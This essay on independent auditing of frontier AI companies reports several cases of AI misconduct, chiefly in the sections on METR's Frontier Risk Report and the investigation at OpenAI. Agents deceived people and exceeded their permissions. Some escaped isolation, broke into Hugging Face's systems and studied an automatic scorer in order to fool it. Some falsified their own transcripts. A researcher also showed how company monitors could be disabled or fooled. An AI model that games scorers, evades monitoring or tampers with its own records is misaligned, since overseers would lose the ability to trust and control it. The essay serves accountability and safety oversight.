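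Later experiments have not settled how much it helps auditors to look inside a model. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), an auditing agent searched for biases planted in 163 medical models. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, though not to hide that they were doing so, and cleared two harmless ones.

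"White-box access" in Larkfield's contract may therefore be less useful than it sounds. Permission to retrain Heron, to use it without chat formatting and to test it without safeguards could be more useful, at least until auditors get better at interpreting a model's internals. The contract should list each of these permissions.

### METR's check of Anthropic's argument

An auditor who checks a written argument needs the company's records and honest answers more than access to the model. In October 2025 METR published an outside review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic's stress-testing team had reviewed internally. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report describes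 itself as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy.

METR started work on August 20 and finished about ten weeks later. By contrast, outside investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. At first only a small group at METR could see the material. They read the unredacted report, the draft internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 fell below one of Anthropic's danger thresholds.

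METR also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training had punished suspicious-looking reasoning, its absence would prove very little. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

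This exchange is a good argument for outside review, even if nobody lied. Anthropic believed something reassuring about its own model and looked harder only when an outsider asked. A reviewer who had seen only the finished report would probably have accepted the original answer.

Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power used for its models had grown.

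METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought that Opus 4 might pursue a bad aim without writing it down, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested had not distorted the results. It also compared the public report with the full one and judged the redactions reasonable. This check is useful because readers can't otherwise know whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

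A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's review before publication. They agreed informally that Anthropic would check only for leaked secrets, and it asked for no changes. That worked for a review that broadly agreed with Anthropic, but a company facing a damning review might dispute what was informally agreed, so this limit belongs in the contract.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. METR reports that Anthropic addressed many of its points, as one would hope, but readers cannot compare the drafts. METR has since become more open about such changes. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 11 and March 3, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. METR (2026) did the same in May for Anthropic's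 argument about the danger of models automating AI research. In both cases, METR promised a further review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* counts the 2025 review among the first level 1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, but the grade seems fair, even modest.

### Four objections

Brundage and his colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They argue that the level should match the danger and that automation may lower the price. Cost is a weak objection for large companies, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties. It is a stronger objection for a start-up, which might drop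 a product rather than pay for even a basic audit.

An auditor with full access could leak a company's secrets, and one who works for several companies might carry ideas between them. Brundage and his colleagues propose vetting auditors, dividing the secrets among them and eventually using cryptography to prove facts about a model without revealing it. METR's small reading group suggests that the simpler measures already work, but the cryptography is much further off. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system for mutually confidential tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

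Only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Brundage and his colleagues propose training academics, pairing large accounting firms with small specialist groups, and protecting auditors who follow good practice from lawsuits. This could probably staff many level 1 audits. But they also warn that demand can exceed supply, and that auditors then start to produce poor work. Several of the co-authors belong to organisations that assess AI companies, so their optimism about growth deserves some caution.

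**Missing standards.** If a company has promised only to "take appropriate measures", an auditor can hardly find that it broke that promise. Brundage and his colleagues acknowledge that many companies' claims are too vague to verify. They want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects auditors of US public companies. They want it to have lasting goals and methods that can change quickly.

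Some guidance has since appeared. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and the methods used to bring out its abilities. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the European Union, issued its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for outside evaluators. This guidance should make tests easier to compare, but it does less to settle how much danger is acceptable. Until someone settles that, auditors will mostly hold companies to promises the companies wrote themselves.

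### Terms to put in the contract

Larkfield can prevent many of these problems by writing the terms below into its contract. Outsiders rarely see such contracts, but they can often tell when a term is missing by looking at what the company and the auditor do and don't publish.

| Term | Warning sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| The exact question and the assurance level | The company announces that it "worked with outside experts" and does not say what they concluded |
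| Criteria and pass marks, fixed before testing | The pass mark first appears in the final report, just above the score |
| Scope, with exclusions and reasons, and a right to follow leads | An audit of one model turns into praise for the whole company |
| Access listed item by item, including retraining and versions without safeguards | The report mentions "API access" and gives no details |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | The report gives no version number or date |
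| Named auditors, with their relevant experience and shareholdings | Nobody signs the report |
| A minimum period that starts when the access works | The auditor receives the model a few days before the launch |
| Private interviews with staff whom the auditor chooses | Managers pick the interviewees or sit in |
| A ban on reading the auditor's private tests or training on them | The tests run on systems where developers can see every question |
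| Rules for isolating risky tests, stopping them and reporting incidents | After an accident, each side thought the other was watching |
| A list of what counts as secret, and who may see it | The company stamps everything "confidential", including the auditor's name |
| A right to publish, with company review limited to secrets and factual errors, and a deadline | The company "approves" the report, or it never appears |
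| A fee that does not depend on the findings | The last payment falls due when the company "accepts" the report |
| A named arbitrator and a time limit for disputes | The audit ends early and neither side will explain why |
| Conditions under which the conclusions expire | The company still cites the audit two models later |

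## What outside investigators were allowed to see in 2026

METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, took on two larger jobs in 2026. In the spring it assessed the AI agents that four companies were using internally, and in the summer it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. What METR published about the terms of both jobs shows how much its conclusions depended on what the companies let it see.

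### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information, such as how their staff use AI agents. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

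METR looked separately at means, motive and opportunity. It judged means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but that they were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

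The evidence on agents' motives came mostly from real misbehaviour. METR collected 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies had privately reported some of these to METR. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

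To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, acting as a misbehaving model would. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. However, it ran this experiment at only one of the four companies. The conclusion also depends on the models' reasoning being honest enough to monitor. Part of METR's evidence for that was the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, and Anthropic's first answer to a similar question in 2025 had been too confident.

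METR's main conclusion was that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It says its wide access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

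METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it used in public, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement. Readers therefore have to trust METR that the evidence they can see fairly represents the rest.

METR's reassurance about large rogue deployments also assumes that the company is looking for them. Two months later, OpenAI was slow to look.

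### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents it had meant to isolate found a way to message one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

On July 29, OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days ending on August 16.

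OpenAI only let the investigators examine events from June 26 to July 13. It said that June 26 was when agents first gained administrator access to the software store they used as a message board, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The investigators had no mandate to check the first claim. These dates excluded the agents' first message boards, in May, and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19.

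The two sides agreed on seven questions, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, because many of the test's tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on such tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. But METR had wanted a full investigation to cover much more, as The Decoder reported in July.

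| What METR wanted in a full investigation | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the unreleased research model behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
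| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned fixes would address the causes | Nothing, because the fixes were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, with some writing done elsewhere |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test what it would do in slightly different circumstances.

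The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, a Sol agent failed to say plainly that an agent had been deceptive, and a second Sol agent assigned to review the case suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them.

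Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". But the investigators thought that without AI, the job would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Another company's model might have caught some of Sol's mistakes, but OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read its transcripts.

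METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also let the investigators use Sol ten times as fast by the last visit as at the first. The credits paid for reading OpenAI's own records, so they were hardly a gift to METR, but they left the investigators dependent on the company for their main tool as well as their evidence.

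### How fuller data changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 selected transcripts and part of the message board. When they asked for more, it supplied about 200 additional transcripts and, late on the last day, the rest of the board. Their August 1 draft said that they could not draw confident conclusions, and the public would have learned little more than that if the investigation had ended on schedule.

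On August 3 the investigators proposed a much broader set of records. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take substantially longer and chose to continue with the existing records. The investigators had already said they would accept this if they could describe the gaps.

During the second visit, the investigators measured those gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

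OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. This method suits the study of a break-in but can miss what the agents did before they decided to break in. For the third visit, the company used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had accessed the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

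Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of what had happened, and of what the agents were collectively trying to do, "shifted greatly" on the last visit. With nearly complete records, the investigators could follow the large joint projects that the attack had grown out of. They also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this tampering, which they found in about 7% of the transcripts. All of it looked like small experiments.

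The final findings differed from OpenAI's own on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, August 26, describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Sol classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour and judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators had no time to check this carefully. If METR is right, the motive was more worrying than OpenAI's account suggests. Studying a scorer in order to fool it is worse than the ordinary cheating of copying an answer, because it could undermine every later test.

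OpenAI deserves much of the credit for the improvement. It measured how incomplete its first transcripts were, told the investigators and invited them back, though the terms did not oblige it to do any of this.

### Redactions and future invitations

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model was trained and used.

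To protect themselves, the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR gave a similar assurance in 2025 about Anthropic's redactions.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclose in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. But they say they "stand by" their substantive claims and conclusions.

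METR was honest to publish this, and there is no particular reason to doubt its facts. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if METR had not wanted another invitation. Emphasis and tone matter in a 91-page report because most people will remember only what METR chose to stress. METR felt this pressure even though it had taken no fee.

### Whether it was a good precedent

The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let its researchers answer questions during a very busy month.

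Jackson and Ford, who write for the AI newsletter Transformer, also credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders and called the three investigators some of the most respected in their field. They objected that a company with a great deal at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI will be able to do so again after the next incident. The investigators partly agree. Cotra wrote on the day of publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily.

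The critics' complaint about scope is stronger than their complaint about who chose the investigators. The three investigators were evidently willing to contradict OpenAI about the agents' motives. But the agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes, so the investigators had no mandate to ask why the company's staff had taken so long to notice.

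### The warnings that OpenAI did not connect

OpenAI's own report supplies most of what is publicly known about that delay. It describes three occasions before the attack when staff saw part of the problem:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27.** A security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
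- **July 5.** After the software store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and told its maker about the flaw on July 6.

The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

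OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The three episodes look more alike now than they did at the time, and a large research network presumably produces many alerts that turn out not to matter. The response on July 5 was quick and, as a software repair, fairly thorough, but OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later without having understood what the agents were doing together.

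The decision on June 27 is harder to defend, because the responders already knew about the message board. Reason judges a safety culture by what an organisation does about the gaps it knows of. At OpenAI, the people who knew of this gap let the test continue, and the leaders who should have weighed the danger had not heard about it. Months earlier, executives had heard the two employees' warning about monitoring. OpenAI's staff seem to have been good at fixing individual faults but poor at asking what those faults had in common. One incident cannot show how OpenAI behaves in general, but the same weakness appeared three times in about six weeks.

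OpenAI's explanation is that misbehaviour by agents does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so an effective response may need several specialist teams. It plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause the work. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff will have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the test continued.

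No outsider has published an independent account of these decisions. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it and it was assisting the company's lawyers. OpenAI says that its technical report concentrates on technical lessons and that a separate review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Still, OpenAI did publish the most embarrassing part of the story, the warnings it had missed.

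### What became of employee-like access

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the promise as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. Such access would solve several problems the summer's investigators had faced. Evaluators already inside the company would not have to wait for an invitation after an incident, or rely on the company to guess which transcripts matter.

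Ten days later, OpenAI began to attach conditions. It published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included giving the company time to fix problems before findings were published. This is normal practice for security flaws, which criminals might otherwise exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

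On November 16 OpenAI announced its pilot of embedded assessments. Two of the four organisations taking part have described fairly substantial projects:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, during training, testing and use within the company (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
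- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

OpenAI's outside assessors can see much less than its employees can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessing organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

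OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about what they learn informally. It said there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

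As of early December, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad the pilot exists and thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its voluntary commitments to the White House and did not mention the September pledge, which looks to him like a retreat. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may yet widen access.

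The pilot's terms are still much better than the summer's. Apollo alone has twice as many people as the whole July investigation had, has months instead of days, and can study training, which the earlier terms excluded. It also negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A level 3 audit would require the authority to examine anything, and the pilot's terms fall well short of that. Closer access seems practical, since METR's researcher had already spent weeks working with Anthropic's internal systems.

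The restrictions on messages and conversations could matter most if something goes wrong again. In June, the evidence that might have exposed the agents' plans was scattered among several teams. An assessor who could read the teams' messages to one another might have put it together, but one who could see only certain models and talk only to approved staff would probably have missed it unless somebody came forward. Under the pilot's rules, an employee whom OpenAI has not approved cannot come forward to Apollo without the company finding out, and few are likely to try after the dismissals in October.

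## How payment by the audited company bends findings

METR took no fee from OpenAI but still worried about being invited back. In most industries, companies pay their auditors and usually choose them too. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that independence is the only justification for outside auditors, who would otherwise duplicate the work of internal ones. AI companies also hire outsiders for skills they lack, but skilled outsiders with a reason to please the company can hardly reassure the public more than its own staff can.

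### Five ways a fee can soften a report

Suppose that Larkfield pays an invented firm, Penhallow, to audit its decision to release Heron. Larkfield's threshold was four break-ins out of ten networks. Its staff counted three and marked two borderline attempts as failures, but Penhallow's auditors at first think that both were break-ins. The fee could affect their report in several ways:

- **Fear of losing the client.** Larkfield will need another audit next year, so the partner in charge calls the two attempts "inconclusive".
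- **Shopping for a lenient auditor.** Before signing, Larkfield asked five firms how they treat borderline attempts, and it hired the one with the most convenient answer.
- **Narrow scope.** Larkfield pays Penhallow to check only whether staff followed the written procedure. They did, and the report truthfully confirms it.
- **Sale of other services.** Penhallow hopes to sell Larkfield monitoring software worth more than the audit.
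- **Unconscious bias.** After two months with Larkfield's engineers, the partner sincerely comes to believe that both attempts failed.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing about another. Even if Larkfield paid the whole fee in advance, for instance, Penhallow would still hope for next year's.

Shopping for an auditor works even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of the five firms has a 30% chance, independently of the others, of judging the borderline attempts to be failures. The chance that at least one firm does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so Larkfield can probably get a clean report that most auditors would have refused to sign. Car owners can shop among garages for emissions tests in the same way. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million such tests in 2013 and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers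 whose cars they failed.

Even an honest auditor can't easily correct a narrow scope, because the company has already decided which questions the audit will cover. The UK AI Security Institute treats an outside evaluator's freedom to choose which risks to evaluate as part of being independent.

A firm can earn more from other services than from the opinion that helps to sell them. Investment banks used to publish advice on the shares of companies whose business they wanted. In 2000, while the NASDAQ share index fell 41%, brokerage analysts rated 99% of the shares they covered "hold" or better, according to figures that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues quote. Since 2002, US law has restricted which other services an auditor may sell to an audit client. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says that this part of the system seems to be working, but that credit rating agencies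 still have a conflict of interest because they earn income from other services.

### When leniency pays

In a simple model, an auditor cares only about money. Let *F* be the future fees the auditor expects from the client, and *q* the chance that a candid report loses that client, so candour costs *qF* on average. Let *p* be the chance that somebody later exposes a lenient report, and *L* the resulting loss from lawsuits, fines and departing clients, so leniency costs *pL* on average. The auditor is better off financially softening the report when *qF* > *pL*.

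Suppose that an auditor, Penhallow, expects $5 million in future fees from Larkfield, the company it audits, and sees a 40% chance of losing them if it is candid. Candour then has an expected cost of $2 million. If leniency has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost Penhallow $20 million, leniency has an expected cost of only $1 million. At a 15% chance of exposure, that cost rises to $3 million, and candour is the better financial choice. The two costs are equal at a 10% chance of exposure.

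| Situation | Cost of candour, *qF* | Cost of leniency, *pL* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = $5m, *q* = 0.4, *L* = $20m, *p* = 0.05 | $2m | $1m | Leniency |
| Exposure is likelier: *p* = 0.15 | $2m | $3m | Candour |
| *p* = 0.15, but Penhallow also expects to sell $5m of software, so *F* = $10m | $4m | $3m | Leniency |
| *p* = 0.15 and *F* = $5m, but softer rivals are waiting, so *q* = 0.8 | $4m | $3m | Leniency |

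A narrow scope lowers *p*, because nobody can accuse Penhallow of missing something that Larkfield never asked it to examine. The model leaves out conscience, which presumably keeps many auditors candid even when candor loses them money. It also treats the firm as one person, though a partner whose career depends on one client may lose much more than the firm does if that client leaves.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen, which had about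 85,000 staff worldwide, collapsed the following year.

Andersen's experience with an earlier client may have suggested a much smaller *L*. Moore and colleagues recount that Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and that US regulators found Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures. Andersen received a $7 million penalty in June 2001.

### What changed when the payer changed

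The bond market provides a better test of how much payment matters in ordinary cases than scandals do, because audits that went well are rarely written about. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

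*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. The comparison with Moody's rules out causes that affected both agencies equally, such as a change in the economy.

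The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. It cut issuers' borrowing costs by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year for a typical issue in 1974. The study cannot show which ratings were right, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. A general correction of harsh ratings would not have favoured those issuers.

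Factory inspections are closer to what an AI auditor does, since the inspector visits a site, talks to staff and records faults. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large firm carried out all the audits. The brand buying the goods paid for some, and the supplier or its agent paid for others. When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5.

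The comparison controls for lasting differences between suppliers, so better factories choosing to pay can't be the whole explanation. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers found no sign in interviews that the decision depended on how well a factory behaved. Still, nobody assigned the payer at random, and the study was mainly about auditors' backgrounds. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence that who pays affects the findings.

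With an 8% drop, the auditors still reported most of the violations they would otherwise have reported. But the study gave every violation equal weight, so inadequate first-aid supplies counted for as much as a locked exit. Short and colleagues recall a factory in Pakistan that passed an audit in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. The drop could matter a great deal if softer auditors leave out the faults that would cost the client most, rather than mostly trivial ones.

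Audits also recorded 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had inspected the same supplier before, regardless of who paid. An AI company that keeps the same evaluators for years gains people who understand its systems, but they may become less suspicious.

An auditor paid by someone other than the audited company can still be biased. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Rules can make it costly for some investors to hold poorly rated bonds, so they benefit when high-yielding bonds get generous ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment and reports that investors' preferences can bias ratings, but that scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Similarly,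 a bank that had already built its customer service on Heron might want a clean audit as much as Larkfield does.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think most auditors do not know when they are being lenient, although the model of costs and benefits assumes that they do. In what they call "moral seduction", small pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and professionals go on believing that their judgements are sound. They advise scepticism towards auditors who vouch for their own independence, even when those auditors are sincere.

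Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult cases that the accounting rules did not settle. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. This difference appeared even though no money changed hands, the title on the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen and had good reason to be careful. However, the difference was only modestly significant statistically, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations fell just short of significance.

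Two more experiments separated the effect of money from that of simply working for someone. In the first, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. Experts had valued the company at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

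Some agents received a fixed fee, others a share of their client's result, and others whatever their client chose to give them afterwards. The method of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents guessed that their role had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, while buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by only $0.1 million.

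In the other experiment, the agents were still biased even though they all received a fixed fee and some never met their client. They were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% took it, but only 25% were that close.

If this applies to auditors, a flat fee will not make them neutral. A larger penalty for leniency may not either, because people can't easily correct a bias they don't know they have. However, the agents were openly on one side before anyone asked them to be neutral, and an auditor should never be. They also played only one session, for a few dollars, and a professional who may have to defend a report in court probably checks it more carefully.

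### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

In a well-known 1981 defence of paid auditors, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that an auditor caught being lenient with one client risks losing its others. Each client's fees may tempt the auditor to be lenient with that client, but they also give it a reason to be strict with the rest, and the largest firms have the most to lose. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the same defence of rating agencies, that no single fee could be worth risking investors' confidence. It also notes that several studies have found that who pays affects the ratings.

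The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that issuer-paid ratings are less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even in the 2008 financial crisis, better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than worse-rated ones. But that ranking could be right even if every rating were too high.

Research on company accounts gives a less consistent picture than the bond study. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the next year has to warn readers of its accounts, which few clients welcome. In 2002 Mark DeFond and colleagues found that auditors who earned more from services other than auditing were no less likely to give this warning. In 2004 William Kinney and colleagues found that companies that had paid their auditors more for miscellaneous services were somewhat more likely to have to correct their published accounts later, but those that had paid more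 for tax work were less likely to. An auditor who handles a company's taxes may know its books better. These studies compare companies that chose their own auditors, so it is hard to separate the effect of a fee from the habits of the companies that pay it.

DeAngelo's argument depends heavily on how many clients the auditor has. Suppose that each client is worth $5 million in future fees, that a candid audit has a 40% chance of losing the client, and that being exposed for leniency would lose the auditor all its other clients. A firm with 100 clients would risk $495 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, so leniency pays only if the chance of exposure is below 0.4%. A specialist firm whose only clients were the six AI companies in the White House agreement would risk just $25 million, so leniency would pay if the chance of exposure was below 8%.

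Exposure may also come too late to matter. Enron's corrections to its accounts in late 2001 went back to 1997, so investors had relied on some false figures for up to about four years. A rare fault in an AI system could stay hidden much longer. If an auditor overlooks a fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, there is a 97% chance that no such disaster will reveal the mistake during a 30-year career. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in let outsiders compare an audit with events sooner, but only if the audit is public.

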